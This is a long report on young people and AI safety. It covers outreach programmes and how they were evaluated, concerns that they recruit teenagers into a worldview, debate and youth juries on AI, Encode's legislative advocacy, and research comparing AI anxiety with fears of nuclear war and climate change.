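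Some teenagers arrive at AI safety without any programme. Huet (2023), in *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*, describes Sonia Joseph, who at 14 discovered *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, popular fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, and read it four times in her teens. Leaf's students seem less committed beforehand. In *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort*, half reported no contact in the previous three months with the main websites and courses on effective altruism, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such material. That leaves more room for the course to have an effect, but it doesn't rule out earlier contact, or an interest in global problems that would have led them to these ideas eventually.

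In the same report, 82.5% of students said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 on average. Much like the SHIC survey results, these figures reflect what students told the organisers at the end of an enjoyable course, and a 17-year-old's career plans may change several more times.

The best evidence comes from a 2023 study by Leaf, and its results were disappointing. Leaf had received 755 applications for the Changemakers Fellowship, a residential programme. Three months after the programme, Harris and Michael Noetel compared the students Leaf had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. Both groups had wanted to take part and had done about equally well in the selection, so the comparison avoids much of the problem in the camp example. Harris reports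 some positive changes, but too few, in his view, to justify the cost. He estimated that the programme was about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's, and he stopped prioritising residential programmes.

Such a comparison could be biased in either direction. A rejected student may lose interest because of the rejection, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, organisers at Yale gave this as a reason not to measure engagement among people they had turned down. A student whom Leaf rejected could also join Non-Trivial or another programme, which would make Leaf look less effective than it was. Three months is also too short to observe careers.

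Harris then moved to online courses, which cost about £250 for each student who completed the full version in early 2024. He was encouraged by the number of applications, students' willingness to recommend the courses and their reports of changed plans. But he does not report comparing these students with rejected applicants, and the residential programme might also have looked good if he had judged it only by its students' reports. The lower cost of the online courses is an advantage only if they change what students do.

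A lottery would show more clearly whether Leaf leads students to enter the field. Leaf could fill its last places by drawing names from the applicants it finds hardest to choose between. It would need about 1,250 winners and 1,250 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30% in the share entering the field. With 200 of each per cohort, that would take seven cohorts, or about three years at the present rate, followed by a long wait for careers to begin. Detecting a larger effect would take fewer students.

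Organisers may not be able to tell which borderline applicants will benefit most, in which case choosing among them by lottery would do little harm. The Yale organisers found no evidence in two years of data that interview scores predicted how engaged accepted students became. The London School of Economics group found a moderate relationship, but *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted* reports that high scores for the written application went with less engagement.

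### Recruiting teenagers into a worldview

Critics object that these programmes recruit people, some as young as 14, into a set of beliefs. Samuel Ratnam, who took part in Atlas and Non-Trivial, told 34th Street Magazine that Non-Trivial's worksheets feel like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". Ratnam himself returned to Non-Trivial to lead discussions, tried to convince others that AI safety is important, and now does alignment research.

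Non-Trivial says that in feedback forms for its early 2026 course, nobody complained of harm from the course's content, its ideology or other people's behaviour. That is reassuring about distress, but not about Ratnam's concern, because students won over by a one-sided course have no reason to complain. Harris was more candid about Leaf's early programmes, writing that there was some evidence of students feeling overwhelmed.

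The way organisers measure success makes the objection more serious. Leaf lists shifts in students' views among its results, so a student who studied the arguments carefully and kept her original opinion would not count as a success on that measure. Leaf also invites applicants to subscribe to newsletters from organisations such as the Center for AI Safety and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice based on effective altruism. The 3,901 applicants in winter 2026, most of whom Leaf rejected, signed up for about 7,000 subscriptions.

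Harris defends such courses by arguing that teenagers already make important choices, such as which subject to study, and that their families and schools usually steer them towards status. A course that suggests other aims gives them more to choose from. This argument is persuasive as long as students know who is offering the course and why. SHIC mostly avoided the term "effective altruism" in its workshops, and one reader called this mildly dishonest. Mukobi didn't mention the movement in his email to Stanford students either. His omission is easier to defend, because people can worry about AI without accepting the rest of the movement's ideas.

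Treating students as a means to an end can also put them off. Crystal Lin resigned as co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto because she disliked "how instrumental I felt". Her mentors wanted the club to introduce ideas, but she found it hard to do that without telling people which careers they should choose. Hassan accepts that the case for running such a club is that he can multiply his impact by convincing others, but he also hopes members will have fun.

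### Money, social background and dissent

In 2023 a large part of the field depended on Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Relying on so few funders left programmes fragile. Atlas, for example, lost one of its two original funders when Bankman-Fried's business collapsed, and it closed a year later. Open Philanthropy has also permanently closed a scholarship for altruistically minded undergraduates.

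Funding has since become somewhat more varied, as each programme still has one dominant source of money but they no longer all share the same one. Leaf and Non-Trivial now rely on several years of support from Carina Initiatives and on parents' fees. SPARC has $120,000 from quantitative trading firms and says it doesn't want them to be its only sponsors. OpenAI's fellowship creates a new kind of dependence, since a young researcher may hesitate to criticise the company that pays for their work.

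The selection methods favour students who already have advantages. A school in Poole, England, passed on a flyer in which Leaf (2026) identified satisfied students by their results in American mathematics contests and a Brazilian science olympiad. Free places help, and Leaf's winter students came from more than 30 countries. But a poor student at a school where nobody has heard of olympiads is less likely to see the flyer. One contributor to *High School EA Outreach* saw no sign in its data that pupils at elite schools were more interested in the ideas than others. Organisers might still prefer elite-school pupils because they expect them to have more influence later.

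The most troubling account comes from a former Atlas fellow whom the magazine calls Alice. She said that at the party on the last night, an instructor took her aside to argue that biological differences might explain why men do better in logical work. He set a timer and told her she could leave when it went off, and she was crying by then. Two other men also challenged her beliefs during the programme. Hassan defends a culture in which people may question any belief in good faith. But an instructor arguing alone with a teenage student at night has power over her, so she can't easily treat the argument as a free exchange of ideas. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania who supports effective altruism, thinks the movement has often failed to condemn such behaviour but doubts that the problem is unique to it.

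Online courses make that situation less likely, though Leaf stopped running residential programmes because of their results, not for safety reasons. SPARC, ESPR and PAIR still bring students together for ten days or more.

Some university groups also had little contact with sceptical academics. Mukobi's plan for Stanford was to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning those who did not share the group's concerns. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, told the Post that the movement's online forums worked like peer review that left out the academic world. He considered climate change a bigger threat, and thought humans would remain involved in too many systems for AI to take control of them within 20 or 30 years. A reading group would benefit from including someone like him. Stanford moved in that direction in 2023, when the Anchorage Daily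 News reported that a postdoctoral fellow would teach alignment as a regular computer science course.

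## Debates, youth assemblies and campaigns led by young people

American teenagers have debated whether developing AGI is immoral, and Irish teenagers have advised politicians on AI, but the risk of humans losing control of AI hardly came up in either case. That risk is a central concern of Encode, an advocacy group that a 15-year-old founded in 2020. Encode has cosponsored state bills on advanced AI. Its founder now refuses to claim that she speaks for the public.

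### Competitive debate

Lincoln-Douglas debate is a one-on-one format in American high schools. Debaters across the country argue the same proposition for two months. They prepare both sides and find out before each round which one they must defend. Each debater presents a case and answers three minutes of questions about it. After the rebuttals, judges vote for whoever argued better.

The National Speech & Debate Association's *Topics* lists "The development of Artificial General Intelligence is immoral" as the Lincoln-Douglas proposition for March and April 2025. It is the only one about AGI in more than 20 years of Lincoln-Douglas topics, although debaters argued about banning lethal autonomous weapons in early 2021. Members choose the topics by vote. *Lincoln-Douglas 2025 March/April Topic* (Kumar, 2025) reports that 35% of the 3,564 students who voted chose the AGI topic.

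Two high school seniors, Zaid Ashraf and Madeline Burke, debated a proposition about artificial general intelligence (AGI) before three judges in a district final on 14 March 2025. The recording is in the City Club of Cleveland's *2025 High School Debate Championship* (2025). Ashraf argued that AGI would widen the gap between rich and poor, let employers treat workers worse, and replace human will. Burke argued that developing technology is part of being human, and that AGI could detect misinformation better than existing tools.

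Neither side mentioned extinction or AI escaping human control in its opening case. Burke even counted autonomy as an advantage, because an autonomous system could resist algorithms that spread falsehoods. Someone worried about loss of control would have asked whether such a system might also resist human control.

Burke also asked Ashraf whether AGI would become moral if everyone had fair access to it. Ashraf called the question nonsensical because fair access would never happen. This was a sensible way to avoid a concession, but an answer would have shown whether he objected to AGI itself or to how companies would distribute it. His argument about human will would have applied even with fair access.

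Debate trains students to find the best evidence for a view they may not hold. It can also mislead them, because they are trying to win, and which arguments win depends on the judges. On parts of the national circuit, debaters are notorious for claiming that almost any policy leads to extinction, since extinction outweighs everything else. Students debating AGI there could easily overstate the risk of extinction, which is the opposite fault to the one in Cleveland.

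Arguing for an assigned side also changes what people believe. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied international university debating competitions that assigned sides at random. Debaters came to think that the facts favoured their side, and an hour of hearing the other side did little to undo this. The motions were not about AGI, but I expect the same effect in debates that are. Having students argue the opposite side next, as they often do at tournaments, should help counter it.

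### Philosophical inquiry

Philosophy for Children, which the American philosopher Matthew Lipman developed in the 1970s, is a form of classroom discussion with no winner. The teacher shows the class a story, picture or short film, and the pupils write down questions it raises and vote on one to discuss. They then sit in a circle and respond to each other, while the teacher asks for reasons and counterexamples without taking a side. At the end, pupils can say whether they changed their minds and why.

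A class could spend an hour on Burke's question about fair access. One pupil might say that AGI would be fine if everyone had it, and another that giving everyone access would make it more dangerous. The teacher could then ask whether they mean the same thing by "fine". This should train pupils to notice unclear words and hidden assumptions, and to change their minds without embarrassment.

No published trial appears to have tested the method on AI risk, and trials of its effect on school attainment have had mixed results. Stephen Gorard, Nadia Siddiqui and Beng Huat See (2015) found that pupils in a trial across 48 English primary schools made about two months' extra progress in reading and maths. A later trial in 198 schools found no benefit for reading. Neither trial shows whether the method would help pupils reason better about a disputed technology.

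Pupils can also reason carefully from false premises. A class that thinks programmers write out every rule a chatbot follows might logically conclude that AI can never surprise its makers. Besides keeping the discussion fair, the teacher therefore needs to explain beforehand how developers train AI systems. The opening material matters too, since a clip from *The Terminator* would lead to very different questions from an article about biased hiring software.

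### Youth assemblies and juries

Organisers of a youth assembly or jury recruit a cross-section of young people, let them question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. Members practise compromise and learn how policy works. The main danger is that the organisers' choice of topics and experts determines much of what the members recommend.

*Irish Young People Decode AI* (Murray, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of six youth juries, each with eight people aged 12 to 22. The National Youth Council of Ireland, which represents youth organisations, ran them with advice from the Ombudsman for Children's Office.

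Applicants each picked the four topics they thought most important. They made 652 picks, which implies about 163 applicants if everyone used all four. Jobs got 107 picks and education got 105. "Experimental AIs & Testing", probably the option closest to the risks of advanced AI, was picked by 25 applicants, or about 15%, and did not become a jury topic.

A computer program drew the 48 jurors at random while trying to match quotas for age, gender, region and other characteristics, but 24 jurors were aged 15 to 17, twice the target, and none were Travellers or Roma. A random draw also can't remove self-selection among applicants. To limit it, the council contacted more than 400 schools and youth groups, many of them in disadvantaged areas, and didn't ask applicants about their interest in AI.

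The jurors met online, then spent a day in Dublin. The timetable allowed half an hour for an expert's talk and questions, two hours for discussion, and almost an hour and a half for agreeing on recommendations. Two members of each jury later checked the draft report against the original notes.

The juries made 61 recommendations, including a publicly owned chatbot for students and a right to an explanation when an employer uses AI to reject a job applicant. None concerns AGI, loss of control or extinction, though none of the juries' six topics dealt directly with those risks. The closest recommendations call for independent audits of AI companies and for impartial bodies to assess the risks of AI products.

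To include the industry's perspective, the council had Microsoft Ireland's national technology officer write briefing papers for five of the six juries. The jury on the environment mainly discussed data centres, which Microsoft operates in Ireland, and Murray names no other outside source for that jury. It still recommended a moratorium on new data centres until they fit the country's emission targets, so the briefing can't have influenced it much. The jury on regulation, which also had a Microsoft paper, concluded that technology companies should not lead the debate on AI laws.

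Six jurors presented the findings to members of the Irish parliament in May 2026. There is no evidence yet that the juries have changed any law.

Ireland had held a similar event in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. According to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report*, 41 delegates aged 12 to 24 discussed parts of the government's AI strategy and presented 12 recommendations to a minister. Some worried that AI might go "too far" and gave the example of Elon Musk's plan to put chips in people's brains, which has little to do with AI escaping control.

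In Britain, about 150 children attended the first Children's AI Summit in February 2025, according to AIhub's *The Children's AI Summit* (2025). The Alan Turing Institute and Queen Mary University of London hosted it. Children submitted ideas beforehand, and those who attended helped refine them into a manifesto for world leaders. ProFuturo's *Children's Voices in AI Development* quotes the manifesto's complaint to politicians: "You draft the laws, but we will bear the cost." DIGIT's *What Do Children Want for the Future of AI?* reports that the children also wanted better education about AI.

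British children addressed the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum by video that June. One of them said in the forum's *WS 376 Elevating childrens voices in AI design* (2025) that AI is the future "but must be monitored". The speaker could have meant deepfakes or superintelligence, whereas in a jury someone can ask participants what they mean.

### Role-played scenarios

Players in an AI scenario game act as governments and AI companies. Each round, they decide how much to spend on research or safety and whether to cooperate, and a facilitator announces the consequences. Such games can show how people who all want to avoid a disaster might still risk one because each fears a rival will get ahead.

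The best-documented simulation game about AI is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Players often raced each other to build advanced AI, and they also made international agreements that proved fragile. These findings are facilitators' impressions, and the paper does not test what young players learn.

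The best evidence of measured effects comes from education about climate change, not AI. In the World Climate simulation, players negotiate emission cuts as national delegations, and a climate model calculates the resulting warming. Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,042 participants in eight countries, without a control group, and found that they knew more about climate change afterwards and felt more urgency about it.

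An AI game could be just as engaging but has no comparable model behind it. Suppose the designer decides that a dangerous AI escapes if the facilitator rolls a one on a six-sided die in any of four rounds. The chance of escape is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%. If a two also counts, it is 80%. Players might remember losing control of the AI without realising that an arbitrary rule made this likely. Letting them see the rule, change it and play again would help.

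### Encode

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, in July 2020. Its first campaign opposed a California ballot measure that would have extended the use of algorithms in bail decisions across the state. Students phoned voters, and the measure lost by 13 percentage points, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the measure, so the students' calls are unlikely to have decided the result.

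Revanur at first feared that officials would give too much authority to unreliable software. In May 2026 she told 80,000 Hours that friends had tried, without much success, to persuade her to take more powerful AI seriously. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out in her first year at university and she began using such systems every day. She now worries more that society is underestimating what AI will be able to do.

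The organisation changed too. The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice* put its membership at 600 students from 40 countries, and The Hindu later reported close to 900 active members. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode could get these volunteers to phone members of Congress but found it hard to turn their efforts into political results. It now has a staff of ten and works mainly through coalitions with groups such as bereaved mothers, conservatives and actors. It has been involved in four major state bills:

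| Bill | Outcome | Main provisions | Encode's role, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety measures for the most powerful models, third-party audits, a way to shut models down | Cosponsor |
| California SB 53 | Became law in September 2025 | Published safety protocols, protection for whistleblowers | Cosponsor |
| New York RAISE Act | Became law in December 2025 | Transparency about safety, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Helped pass it |
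| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in 2026 | Third-party audits of safety practices | Helped pass it |

Organisations that cosponsor a bill in California can join the negotiations over its text, so Encode clearly had access, but it is harder to establish whether Encode changed the result. A sceptic could point out that SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and that politicians were already more worried about AI by the time SB 53 passed. Governor Gavin Newsom also appointed an expert commission after he vetoed SB 1047, and its recommendations formed the core of SB 53.

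Revanur accepts much of this but replies that the fight over SB 1047 built the coalition and led Newsom to appoint the commission. Her most specific claim is that SB 53 covers AI systems that companies use internally but have not released, mainly because Encode resisted industry pressure to remove that part. If so, Encode made a real difference, since a company's most capable system may well be one that the public can't use. But Revanur has an obvious interest in this account, and drafts and correspondence from the negotiations would be better evidence.

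Encode's claims about its national work are also hard to check. It says that it built and still runs the coalition that defeated a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025, and such a large margin makes it hard to show that any one group was decisive. In the interview, Revanur shared the credit with allied organisations.

OpenAI paid attention to Encode's campaigns. In 2025, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53 and opposing OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, a sheriff's deputy served an OpenAI subpoena on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, during dinner at his home. OpenAI called this routine litigation. Revanur publicly criticised the subpoena but also said that OpenAI wanted to be "a force for good", partly because Encode would have to negotiate with the company again. OpenAI later backed the Illinois bill, which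 Revanur attributes partly to pressure from the company's employees.

Encode's funders have changed along with its aims. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, names the Omidyar Network as the main funder in the early years, when Encode focused on criminal justice and surveillance. Current funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which both support work on existential risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $250,000 for general support. That grant came more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so it can't explain why Revanur changed her mind, though such money may make it easier for Encode to keep working on the subject.

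Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at leading AI companies, but it says in *Donate* that it has accepted donations from ordinary employees at all of those AI companies. Employees who want stricter rules for their own industry may also own shares in a company that would benefit from rules its rivals find harder to meet.

### Speaking for a generation

Saheb Gulati and Jason Hausenloy were 17 and 19 when their organisation, the Center for Youth and AI, published its 2024 poll of teenagers. Hausenloy told TIME that they wanted young people to be "represented, prepared and protected". The organisation researches how AI affects young people, produces educational material and advocates for safe AI development. Its profile lists a team of three, with links to Berkeley, Georgia Tech, Stanford and a private school in Sacramento. The team is not representative of young people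 in general, although it can commission surveys that are.

Gulati argued that growing up with digital technology gives his generation a unique perspective. This is clearly true for some problems. The Irish jurors knew how easily their friends got around age checks. They also hadn't known that they could complain to Ireland's media regulator about harmful content, and the regulator would want to know that. But growing up with chatbots doesn't give anyone experience of an AI that resists being switched off. The best reason to listen to young people about that risk is that they would live with the consequences for longest.

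Encode's priorities differ from those of most young people. At the top of its website, it names the dangers of bioweapons, harm to children, loss of liberty and AI escaping human control. That list omits jobs and the environment, which both worry young adults. But harm to children is closer to what teenagers talk about, and Revanur says Encode looks for election candidates with plans to address job losses as well as catastrophic risks.

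In 2024 Revanur told TIME that Encode had previously spoken on behalf of its generation without hard numbers. By 2026 she considered it almost impossible to say "I am the voice of the people", because views on AI are so varied and often only half formed. She would rather bring in groups that already have a position and let them speak for themselves, but Aspen Digital's 2026 speaker biography, *Sneha Revanur*, still calls Encode "a movement of young people".

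A campaign group doesn't need to be typical of its generation to be right. If AI could escape human control, it would be dangerous however many teenagers had thought about it. Whether the group is typical matters only when campaigners use their age as evidence of what other young people want. A legislator who hears from a 20-year-old lobbyist should ask the same questions as with any other lobbyist, including who pays for the work and how the group decided on its position.

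Many other young activists focus on harms that are already happening. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission accusing Replika, an AI companion app, of deceptive marketing and of encouraging emotional dependence. Tech Policy Press's *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* recommends that policymakers work with youth-led coalitions such as GoodforMEdia and Design It For Us, both of which grew out of concern about social media. GoodforMEdia's founder co-wrote the article.

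Others are more worried about losing access to AI. The Irish jury on chatbots opposed banning AI applications for young people, while the jury on education feared that pupils who couldn't pay for the best tools would fall behind. The jury on regulation wanted public money and equipment so that libraries and local groups could use AI without relying on commercial products. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Our Youth's Perspective 2025* (2025), young speaker Brynn Santos warned that banning AI out of fear might deny society its benefits.

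Some young people also distrust regulation. Delegates at the 2022 Irish assembly were concerned about too little regulation, but also about "over-zealous legislation" that limits the freedom to create AI. Organised youth campaigns against AI laws are much less visible than Encode, perhaps because the industry already pays professional lobbyists to make that case. According to 80,000 Hours, Leading the Future, one group opposed to regulation, had $125 million for the 2026 elections. A politician who consulted only youth-led organisations could therefore overestimate how united young people are in favour of regulation.

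## Effects on anxiety, study and career plans

Many young people worried about nuclear war in the 1980s, and many worry about climate change now, but there is little evidence that these worries have made them ill. Studies of "AI anxiety" mostly measure fear of falling behind or losing a career, not fear of catastrophe. A few students have left university because of what they believe about AGI, but the available figures don't suggest that this is common.

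### Fear of nuclear war

In September 1983, three children told a committee of the US House of Representatives about their fear of nuclear war. *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears* (Mirga, 1983) quotes 11-year-old Jessica Fiedler, who said many children were scared they might not have a future. Republicans on the committee had strongly objected to the testimony.

The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack had started studying the subject five years earlier. Between 1978 and 1980 they gave questionnaires to 1,143 American high school students. Most were concerned about some aspect of the nuclear threat, but very few had taken an active political position. In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, Beardslee (1986) calls these results preliminary. He and Mack had not sampled systematically, and the students knew what the researchers were interested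 in because all the questions were about nuclear matters.

Jerald Bachman's surveys avoided both problems. Each year he asked more than 16,000 randomly sampled high school seniors about many subjects. Between 1976 and 1982, the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% to 31%. By 1982, about 36% of all seniors agreed or mostly agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind in their lifetime. But most also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

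Other researchers looked at what went with the fear. Beardslee describes three of their studies, and Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987), in *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war*, report a fourth:

| Sample | How common the fear was | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 6,851 aged 12–18 | 81% named war among their three main fears | More anxiety among those confident they could help prevent war |
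| California, 913 aged 11–19 | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war | Better self-esteem and more hope of preventing war |
| Toronto, over 1,000 students | 51% named war and peace among their three main worries | More thought about their own future, more sense of political influence |
| American Midwest, 270 adolescents | A majority were highly concerned | More pessimism about the world's future and their own |

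The first three suggest that frightened teenagers were engaged, not withdrawn. The fourth doesn't quite contradict them, since someone can think hard about the future and still expect it to be bad. None of the four shows that fear caused anything. For example, a teenager who follows the news would probably be both more worried about war and more interested in politics. Teenagers who feel able to influence politics also may not try to.

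The psychiatrist Robert Coles concluded from his own interviews that deep concern was largely confined to upper-class children whose parents belonged to the anti-nuclear movement, and that some children might be pretending to be worried. Beardslee replied that Coles had not explained how many children he interviewed or how he chose them. Bachman's data contradict the claim about class, because seniors who didn't plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did.

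Coles's observation that worried children carried on with their usual activities was better supported. Beardslee accepted that no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious psychological illness, but added that no large study had looked for it. Kari Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) followed Finnish adolescents for five years and found that those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to have a common mental disorder as young adults. The fear may have contributed to these disorders, or it may have been an early sign that these teenagers were prone to anxiety.

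### The dispute over nuclear lessons

Some teachers taught about nuclear war in a way that seems almost designed to frighten. *Mounting Concern Over Nuclear War Begins To Involve Nation's Schools* (DeAbreu, 1982) describes Chicago pupils discussing where to put the morgue after a bomb hit their city. At a private school in Massachusetts, seniors held hands in silence and imagined that the person in front of them would die in a nuclear war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Over Nuclear Age Education* (1985), the president of Educators for Social Responsibility, a teachers' group that promoted such lessons, more soberly called the issue "updating civics education".

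Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn argued in 1985 that nuclear education might be creating the anxiety it was meant to relieve, and that it recruited children to their teachers' politics. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* cites them against Mack, who had said that the arms race was harming young people emotionally. *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, quotes letters from pupils aged 10 to 12 whose teachers had made them read *Warday*, a novel about nuclear war. One prayed to be "lucky and die". A campaigner selected the letters, and they don't show how frightened the children were before reading the book.

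Dawn Schell, a master's student in Canada, tested the critics' main claim. Twelve-year-olds in Burnaby, British Columbia, took ten 40-minute lessons on handling anger, images of the enemy, life in the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons and what pupils could do to help bring about peace. *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety* (Schell, 1986) compared them with pupils in similar classes who did not take the lessons.

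| Measure | Lessons: before | Lessons: after | No lessons: before | No lessons: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they could help prevent nuclear war (average score) | 9.8 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| War among three greatest worries | 63% | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| Peace among three greatest hopes | 44% | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| No fear or worry about nuclear war in the past month | 36% | 25% | 31% | 58% |

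Adelson and Finn were partly right, because the lessons apparently made war a more prominent worry for pupils. But on a standard questionnaire about how pupils felt at that moment, anxiety rose only slightly and stayed within the normal range. The pupils also became more convinced that they could help prevent war. Their scores on this belief rose about 2.2 points more than those of the other classes, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for ten lessons.

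The study has serious weaknesses. The teachers had volunteered, and Schell matched the classes instead of assigning them at random. Three principals withdrew their schools because parents objected, so the most worried families may be missing. The number of pupils who took the lessons and answered the questionnaires fell from 170 to 102, and the percentages from before the lessons include pupils who later dropped out. Much of the difference between the groups comes from a large, unexplained fall in reported fear in the classes without lessons.

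### Climate anxiety

In the best-known study of climate anxiety, Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, paid for the study. According to *Hope and Fear*, a study of Californian adolescents that cites the results, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% said the future is frightening and 39% were hesitant to have children. More than half also agreed that humanity is doomed, which is much closer to a concern about existential risk than to ordinary worry about the weather.

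About 45% of respondents said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. These are self-reports rather than diagnoses, and could range from sometimes finding it hard to concentrate after reading the news to no longer going to classes. Hickman and colleagues asked only about climate change, as Beardslee and Mack had asked only about nuclear war, so their survey doesn't show how distress about climate change compares with distress about exams, money or a parent's illness. Respondents who thought their government had responded badly were more distressed. Government failure may have upset them, or distressed people may have judged governments more harshly.

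Later studies found high levels of worry but less despair than these figures suggest. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* reports that 91% of participants were worried about the effects of climate change, yet their average distress was in the middle of the scale and hardly changed over a year. They were more likely to feel concerned than hopeless or scared. However, 71.5% did not believe their own actions were making a difference. Studies are hard to compare because, according to *Scoping review*, a 2026 survey of the field, researchers define climate anxiety, worry and distress inconsistently.

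Climate anxiety seems to be associated with action more often than with inaction. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* cites several studies in which anxious people were more likely to act, but warns that intense anxiety can have the opposite effect. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students and found that climate anxiety was less closely linked to depression among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning. They found no such difference for individual action, such as recycling.

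But in the interviews for *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change*, young people who saw themselves as activists seemed more likely to describe symptoms of anxiety. Both results could be true if worried people are more likely to become activists, and activism then protects some of them from depression. Only a study that follows people from before they join a campaign could test this.

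### Three differences with AI

Experts disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic danger at all. This makes it harder for a teacher to tell a frightened pupil how worried to be about AI than about nuclear war or climate change. Experts in the 1980s disagreed about what a nuclear war would do, but nobody doubted that the weapons existed, and climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming.

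Young people also use AI every day, including for homework, whereas teenagers in 1983 had no everyday contact with nuclear missiles. This familiarity could make the danger seem absurd, but it could also make it harder to put out of mind, since a pupil who would rather not think about AI may still have to use it in class.

The third difference is that AI threatens jobs as well as survival. The Toronto researchers could ask about unemployment, career plans and nuclear war as separate subjects. But an AI system that could take control from humanity could presumably also do most jobs, so a student who expects AGI soon has two reasons to be anxious. If she tells a researcher that AI makes her anxious about the future, the researcher may not be able to tell whether she means jobs or survival, and she may not have separated the two herself.

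### Studies of AI anxiety

Most academic research on AI anxiety covers university students and fears about study and work. For example, Jin, Wu and Jin (2026), in *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students*, surveyed 1,610 people aged 18 to 30 online in November 2025. They used a 21-item scale:

- eight items on learning to use AI and keeping up with it
- six on AI replacing jobs
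- four on misuse and unforeseen social consequences
- three on humanlike AI being frightening

Two thirds of the items are therefore about learning and jobs. Only the four on misuse and unforeseen consequences are close to the topic of loss of control, and a respondent could get a high total score from the other 17 alone.

Jin and colleagues found that depression and AI anxiety were connected, mainly through fatigue and the fear of falling behind in AI. To try to work out which came first, they used a statistical method that draws arrows between symptoms, and repeated the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of their data. An arrow linked fatigue with the fear of falling behind in 90% of the resamples, which is good evidence of a connection. But it ran from fatigue to the fear only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Even a more consistent direction would not have proved cause,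 because everyone answered only once.

The influence could run both ways. A student who is exhausted and depressed may feel unable to keep up with new technology, while one who thinks AI will make her degree worthless may become depressed. Something else, such as a heavy workload, could also cause both problems. The depression questionnaire covered symptoms over the previous two weeks, so it could identify students who might need help but not diagnose them.

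Other recent surveys are narrower still:

- AL-Nasa’h, Al-Tarawneh and Alhwayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, surveyed 820 engineering and IT students in Jordan about AI anxiety and their careers.
- Pakiş Çetin and Bilgin (2026), in *Factors associated with job finding anxiety among senior health sciences students*, studied final-year students in Turkey.
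- *Career anxiety in the age of artificial intelligence*, from Bangladesh, measured career anxiety with a single question that had four possible answers.
- *Development and psychometric validation of the ethical AI Dilemma Anxiety Scale* concentrates on the conflict between the convenience of AI and academic honesty.

A student could score high in all four because of a dissertation and a difficult job market.

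There is even less evidence on adolescents. The 42% of people aged 14 to 29 who told Gallup that AI makes them feel anxious may feel that way only briefly. Clinicians would want to know how long the anxiety lasts, whether the person can control it, and whether it interferes with sleep, school or friendships. No published study appears to have asked adolescents these questions about AI catastrophe. Some adolescents are probably very distressed by the prospect, but there is no reliable estimate of how many.

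### Students who leave university

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left because she was afraid AGI would cause human extinction. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes in 2025, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. *No Fate But What We Make*, a blog post that draws on the Forbes article, says she now writes for the Center for AI Safety. The post also says Adam Kaufman gave up physics and computer science at Harvard to work on deceptive AI behaviour at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

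Both of them left to work on the problem that worried them. Similarly, the anxious students in Toronto felt more able to influence politics.

The blog post calls this a "rare dropout wave", but it names only two people. Harvard and MIT have roughly 11,500 undergraduates in total, so two students are less than 0.02% of them. If the true number were 20 times as high, it would be 40 students, or about 0.3%. The post also claims that half of Harvard undergraduates consider extinction risk from AI as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war, but the figure in the 2024 student survey was about 40%.

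University statistics would probably not reveal a small wave of such departures, because even at these two universities a few percent of each entering class don't graduate within six years, for reasons that include illness, money and start-ups. Futurism notes that many students are dropping out to join AI companies. These students may share Blair's belief that AGI is coming soon, but they respond to it very differently.

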